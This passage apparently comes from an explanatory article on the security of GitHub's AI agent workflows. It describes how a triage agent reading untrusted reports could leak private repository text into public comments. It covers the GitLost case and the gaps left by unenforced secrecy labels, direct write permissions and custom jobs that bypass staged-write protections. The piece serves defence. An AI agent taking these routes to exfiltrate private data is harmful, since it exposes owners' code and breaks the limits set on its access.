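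A more flexible system could add the tag only when the agent first reads private data. The triage agent could then answer most reports normally and lose the ability to post publicly only in runs where it opened a private repository. An attacker could stop the agent from replying by getting it to open a private file first, which would be annoying but much better than a leak.

Either version would sometimes block a harmless answer. An agent might read a private component, find nothing relevant and then write a reply based only on public code. The software can't determine which material influenced the reply, so it would have to block the reply or ask a person to approve it.

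### Whether GitHub has begun to enforce secrecy

In mid-2026, GitHub tracked secrecy labels but did not enforce them. GitHub Next said at the time that enforcement would come later and would eventually cover other sources, such as Slack channels and Jira boards.

There is no clear sign that GitHub has started. The closest is Rojas's account of the October release, which cites other coverage saying agents can now run in small virtual machines, with "enclaves" designed to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. Enclaves are aimed at the right problem, but the description doesn't establish whether one would block a public comment containing private text. A stronger virtual machine alone would not have stopped GitLost, because the agent never had to break out of its container.

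In November, GitHub's front page for the tool listed six layers of defence, which did not include enforcing secrecy labels. GitHub's reference page for the filter covers trust levels but not secrecy. Owners should therefore assume for now that the software will not stop an agent from copying private text into a public comment.

The front page mentions the lethal trifecta and says the tool "cuts every leg". GitHub illustrates this with a sandbox that keeps private data away from the agent, a filter for untrusted content and a firewall that restricts outside connections. But its diagram defines private data as "secrets and credentials", which leaves out private source code. The gateway can still give the agent a private file if the owner's token allows it. A triage workflow has to relax the filter to read strangers' reports, and its comments go out through staged writes, which the firewall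 permits. A workflow that uses all six layers can therefore still have all three properties of the trifecta.

### Gaps left by configuration

Until secrecy enforcement is available, the developer's simplest protection is a token that can't open private repositories. If the workflow needs a broader token for another purpose, the developer can restrict the agent's GitHub tools to public repositories. GitHub Next says this setting limits which repositories the agent can access, but GitHub's reference page describes it less clearly, as the scope of the filtering policy. The developer should therefore test it by asking the agent to read a harmless file in a private repository.

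Direct write permissions and custom jobs can reopen a way out, because the October release's protections do not cover them, as InfoQ reported.

Direct write permission lets the agent change the repository without a staged write. If the triage developer granted it for issues, the agent could comment on any issue in the project with no per-run cap and no cleaning of the text, because the separate writing job applies both. An owner might grant this permission to get around a refused comment without realising that it also bypasses those safeguards.

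A custom job is one that the developer adds to GitHub's standard ones. It might send the agent's report to a chat channel or update a website. GitHub describes such jobs as separate trust boundaries and says they don't inherit all the protections of staged writes. Suppose the triage agent can't comment in public, but a custom job copies its private report to the project's status page every night. What the agent writes can then reach the public, although its own permissions haven't changed. To find this route, the developer would have to follow the report through the later jobs to the status page.
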